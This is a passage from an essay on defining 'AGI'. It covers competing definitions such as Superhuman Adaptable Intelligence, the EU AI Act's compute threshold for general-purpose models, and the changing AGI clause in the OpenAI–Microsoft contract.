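| Apply it to today's LLMs | Models that can attempt almost any request in language | Chess programs, Cyc, robots without language | No word for what comes next |
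| Reserve it for a mechanism | Systems with, for example, symbols or a world model | Equally able systems that work another way | Somebody has to look inside |
| Qualify it by kind | Each route to AGI, under its own name | Nothing, though hybrids fit badly | "AGI" still needs a definition |
| Replace it | Whatever the new term covers | Whatever the new term excludes | The new term may be just as vague |

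Under the neutral proposal, anyone calling Astra AGI would have to say which settings and software it used, and what standard it met on which tasks. This is cumbersome, but leaving such details to a footnote can mislead readers. OpenAI, for example, compares Astra with Sol on ARC-AGI-3 in a table and mentions only in a footnote that Astra ran with changed settings.

A stated boundary also needs a date. The same post introduces a feature of Codex, OpenAI's programming product, that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. The feature was experimental at launch, but OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. The claim "Astra in Codex can finish this project" might therefore become true from one month to the next without any change to the network.

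The neutral proposal doesn't specify which tasks a system must perform. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. People who use the term neutrally would need to agree on a collection of tests and accept that a different collection might give a different answer.

Applying "AGI" to today's LLMs avoids this work by using a much lower standard. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. People who lose language through brain damage may still be able to play chess or do mathematics, but Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in LLMs. Chen and colleagues would also apply the term to current models.

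If the first LLMs were already AGI, however, the AGI era began several years before the release of Astra, which is when Brockman says it began. This usage also gives the same name to a model that could barely hold a conversation and one that helps to improve a theorem. People would still need a word for the more demanding standard that Brockman and Marcus are arguing about, and the two would probably have the same argument about the new word.

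Marcus has often seemed to favour reserving the term for systems that work differently from LLMs. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he distinguishes LLMs from AGI and expects the real revolution to come from AGI. When ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, Marcus called this "extraordinarily vindicating", but he didn't treat having the right mechanism as enough to conclude that Astra was AGI. He also wanted to know how robust the ability was.

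He also complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works. This is a serious problem for any definition based on mechanism. Companies keep the details of their models secret, and OpenAI's own tests found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's. A regulator or a customer could test what Astra does, but would have to rely on OpenAI's account of what happens inside.

A more modest proposal is to qualify the term. In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, discussed "prosaic" AGI, which people would build by scaling up familiar techniques, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He wanted a name for this possibility because researchers could start studying its risks with the techniques they already had. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, writes about "brain-like AGI", whose learning algorithms would follow the same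 main principles as the brain's. He doesn't assume that it would have human motives.

The labels "prosaic" and "brain-like" let people make a claim about one kind of AGI without making it about all AGI. If Byrnes argues that brain-like AGI would have a certain weakness, an LLM without that weakness doesn't refute him. But what counts as prosaic changes over time, because techniques that were exotic in 2016 are familiar now, and a network that plans with a learned world model might be both prosaic and brain-like. Neither label specifies how capable a system must be to count as AGI.

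### Replacing the term

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). They sort existing definitions by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by whether the definition covers any task, any important task, any task humans can do, or any important task humans can do. They argue that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that every definition they list fails at least one of these requirements. For example, they consider Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it describes human abilities as general, and they say the charter's definition can't be assessed because the list of valuable tasks keeps growing.

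An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly it learns. They argue that AI should specialise, so that the AI that folds our proteins isn't also the one that folds our laundry. As evidence, they cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and "negative transfer", in which training a network on conflicting tasks makes it worse at some of them.

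Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialisation, but oddly, their definition of SAI requires a system to be able to learn every human task. They could answer that the system only has to learn each task when somebody needs it, and can specialise then. That makes SAI more feasible than a machine that does everything at once, but still about as broad as most definitions of AGI. They are also inconsistent about its breadth, since their abstract includes only important human tasks while their formal definition includes all of them.

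SAI isn't obviously easier to assess, either. Suppose system A learns nine of ten tasks in an hour each but can never learn the tenth, while system B learns all ten in three hours each. Only B could be an SAI, even though A is faster on nine tasks. A tester therefore has to measure the range of tasks as well as the speed, and that range is as open-ended as the charter's. The tester must also decide which tasks outside the human range are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues don't define "utility", but they mention economic value and agreement within society as possible standards.

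The definition of SAI is neutral about architecture, though the paper isn't. It recommends world models and argues that the errors of LLMs build up as they write. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 500 tokens would be entirely right less than 1% of the time. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the system can't recover from them. A model that runs its own program, finds a mistake and corrects it violates the second assumption. The argument from error rates is about which machines will succeed, and people could reject it while accepting SAI as a definition.

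A replacement term can also refer to a particular mechanism. 商傳媒's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026) reports that Alexandre Lebrun, chief executive of LeCun's company AMI Labs, opposes the term "AGI". The article suggests that "world models" would direct attention to what tools can really do. But a world model is one kind of component, and AMI Labs would benefit from the change because it is developing world models.

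Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) go further in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* and reject AGI as a goal without proposing another single goal in its place. They argue that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus, encourages bad science, and hides the values involved in choosing what to build. They also describe a "generality debt", in which researchers rely on a promise of generality to put off decisions about what a system is for and how to test it. They recommend specific goals, several approaches, and more involvement from other disciplines and the communities that AI affects.

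A hospital, for example, could ask for a system that finds lung tumours as reliably as its radiologists, and doctors could check whether a system met that standard. Nobody could check a promise to contribute to AGI in the same way. This is a good argument against using AGI as a target for most research projects, but a less convincing one for abandoning the term, because some questions are about very broad ability. A government can't study tumour detection to find out what will happen to employment if machines can do most office work.

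In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus responds to Chen and colleagues that his bigger problem is with their question, because it treats intelligence as one thing. He argues that human-level intelligence is "a tangle of related things", so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. He also warns that "AGI" suggests the robots of science fiction, even when the person using the term only means broad ability.

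Magnus is less reliable on the term's history. Goertzel and Legg chose it in the early 2000s, before deep learning popularized the habit of calling all machine learning "AI", which he says gave rise to the term. His main point doesn't depend on this history. People's abilities tend to go together closely enough that one word often describes them well enough. But when a machine is superb at mathematics and can't remember what happened last week, a list of its abilities is more informative than a yes or no on whether it has general intelligence.

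Geoffrey Irving, of the UK's AI Security Institute, has defended the term by arguing that it can be vague close up and still useful from afar. Similarly, a driver in Scotland can follow the signs to London even though nobody can point to the exact house where the city ends. In 2005, "AGI" distinguished the ambition to build broadly capable machines from work on chess programs, and nobody needed an exact boundary to understand the difference.

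Irving's reply is a good answer to people who think a vague term must be meaningless. It is much less helpful for deciding whether Astra qualifies, because Astra is a borderline case. It also doesn't help lawyers much, since they often need to know exactly where the boundary is.

### The EU's test for generality

The EU's AI Act has rules for "general-purpose AI models" but doesn't use the term AGI. It defines these models as ones that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition mentions models trained on large amounts of data as an example but doesn't require this kind of training, so as written it is nearly architecture-neutral.

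Companies need something easier to check, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give two indicators. A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a transformer is

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

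By this estimate, a model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

Suppose a successor to Cyc, the hand-written collection of common sense, could discuss almost any subject and plan as well as a well-educated adult. If it contained 25 million statements and the computer performed a million operations to check and store each one, the total would be 2.5 × 10¹³ operations, about one four-billionth of the Commission's threshold. Any searching the program did to answer questions, however extensive, wouldn't count because it would happen after training. The program would therefore fall far short of the Commission's indicator, even though it would be one of the most general machines ever built.

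Under the guidelines, a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it displays the generality that the Act requires, and a model above it can fall outside the definition if it doesn't. A regulator could therefore include the new Cyc, but would have to justify this by its abilities rather than by the threshold.

The Act's description of an "AI system" clearly allows for programs that reason from encoded knowledge, but the Act doesn't define "AI model", so lawyers could dispute whether a collection of hand-written rules is one. If it isn't one, it can't be a general-purpose AI system either, because the Act requires such a system to be based on a general-purpose model. The new Cyc might then escape these rules, although the rules for high-risk uses could still apply to it.

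The indicators are sensible for now, since the broadly capable models on the market are large networks, and a company can calculate training operations before it knows everything a model can do. Because the legal definition is neutral, the Commission can change the indicators if a different kind of machine succeeds. If the law's central term covered only neural networks, the EU would have to change the law itself.

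The threshold also leaves out the software around a model. Astra's training took the same number of operations whichever harness it uses, so the software change that raised its best ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points does not affect this indicator. A law based on what products can do would need the neutral proposal's stated system boundary, and regulators would have to retest products when the software changed.

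### The AGI clause

Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI later said that Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology and that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The charter's definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", gave the board a lot of freedom. If the board had announced AGI, Microsoft would have lost its right to the most valuable technology, so the two companies had opposite interests in how to read that phrase.

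In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition allows any architecture, but it has little to do with intelligence, because a narrow program that designed very profitable drugs could meet it, while a brilliant system with high running costs might not.

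OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The announcement did not define AGI, so the experts could have agreed about everything a model did and still disagreed about whether the payments should stop.

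In April 2026, the companies changed the payments so that they no longer depend on how OpenAI's technology progresses. OpenAI now shares revenue until 2030, up to a total limit. Microsoft keeps its licence to the models and products until 2032, but no longer exclusively, and OpenAI can sell through other cloud companies. Astra went on sale through Amazon's cloud service as well as Microsoft's.

A neutral definition with a stated boundary could have made the older clause workable, but the contract would have had to specify the tasks, the pass mark, the permitted software and who would run the tests. With billions of dollars at stake, both companies would have had reason to dispute each of these. Under the published 2026 terms, Brockman can announce the AGI era without changing how long OpenAI has to pay Microsoft.
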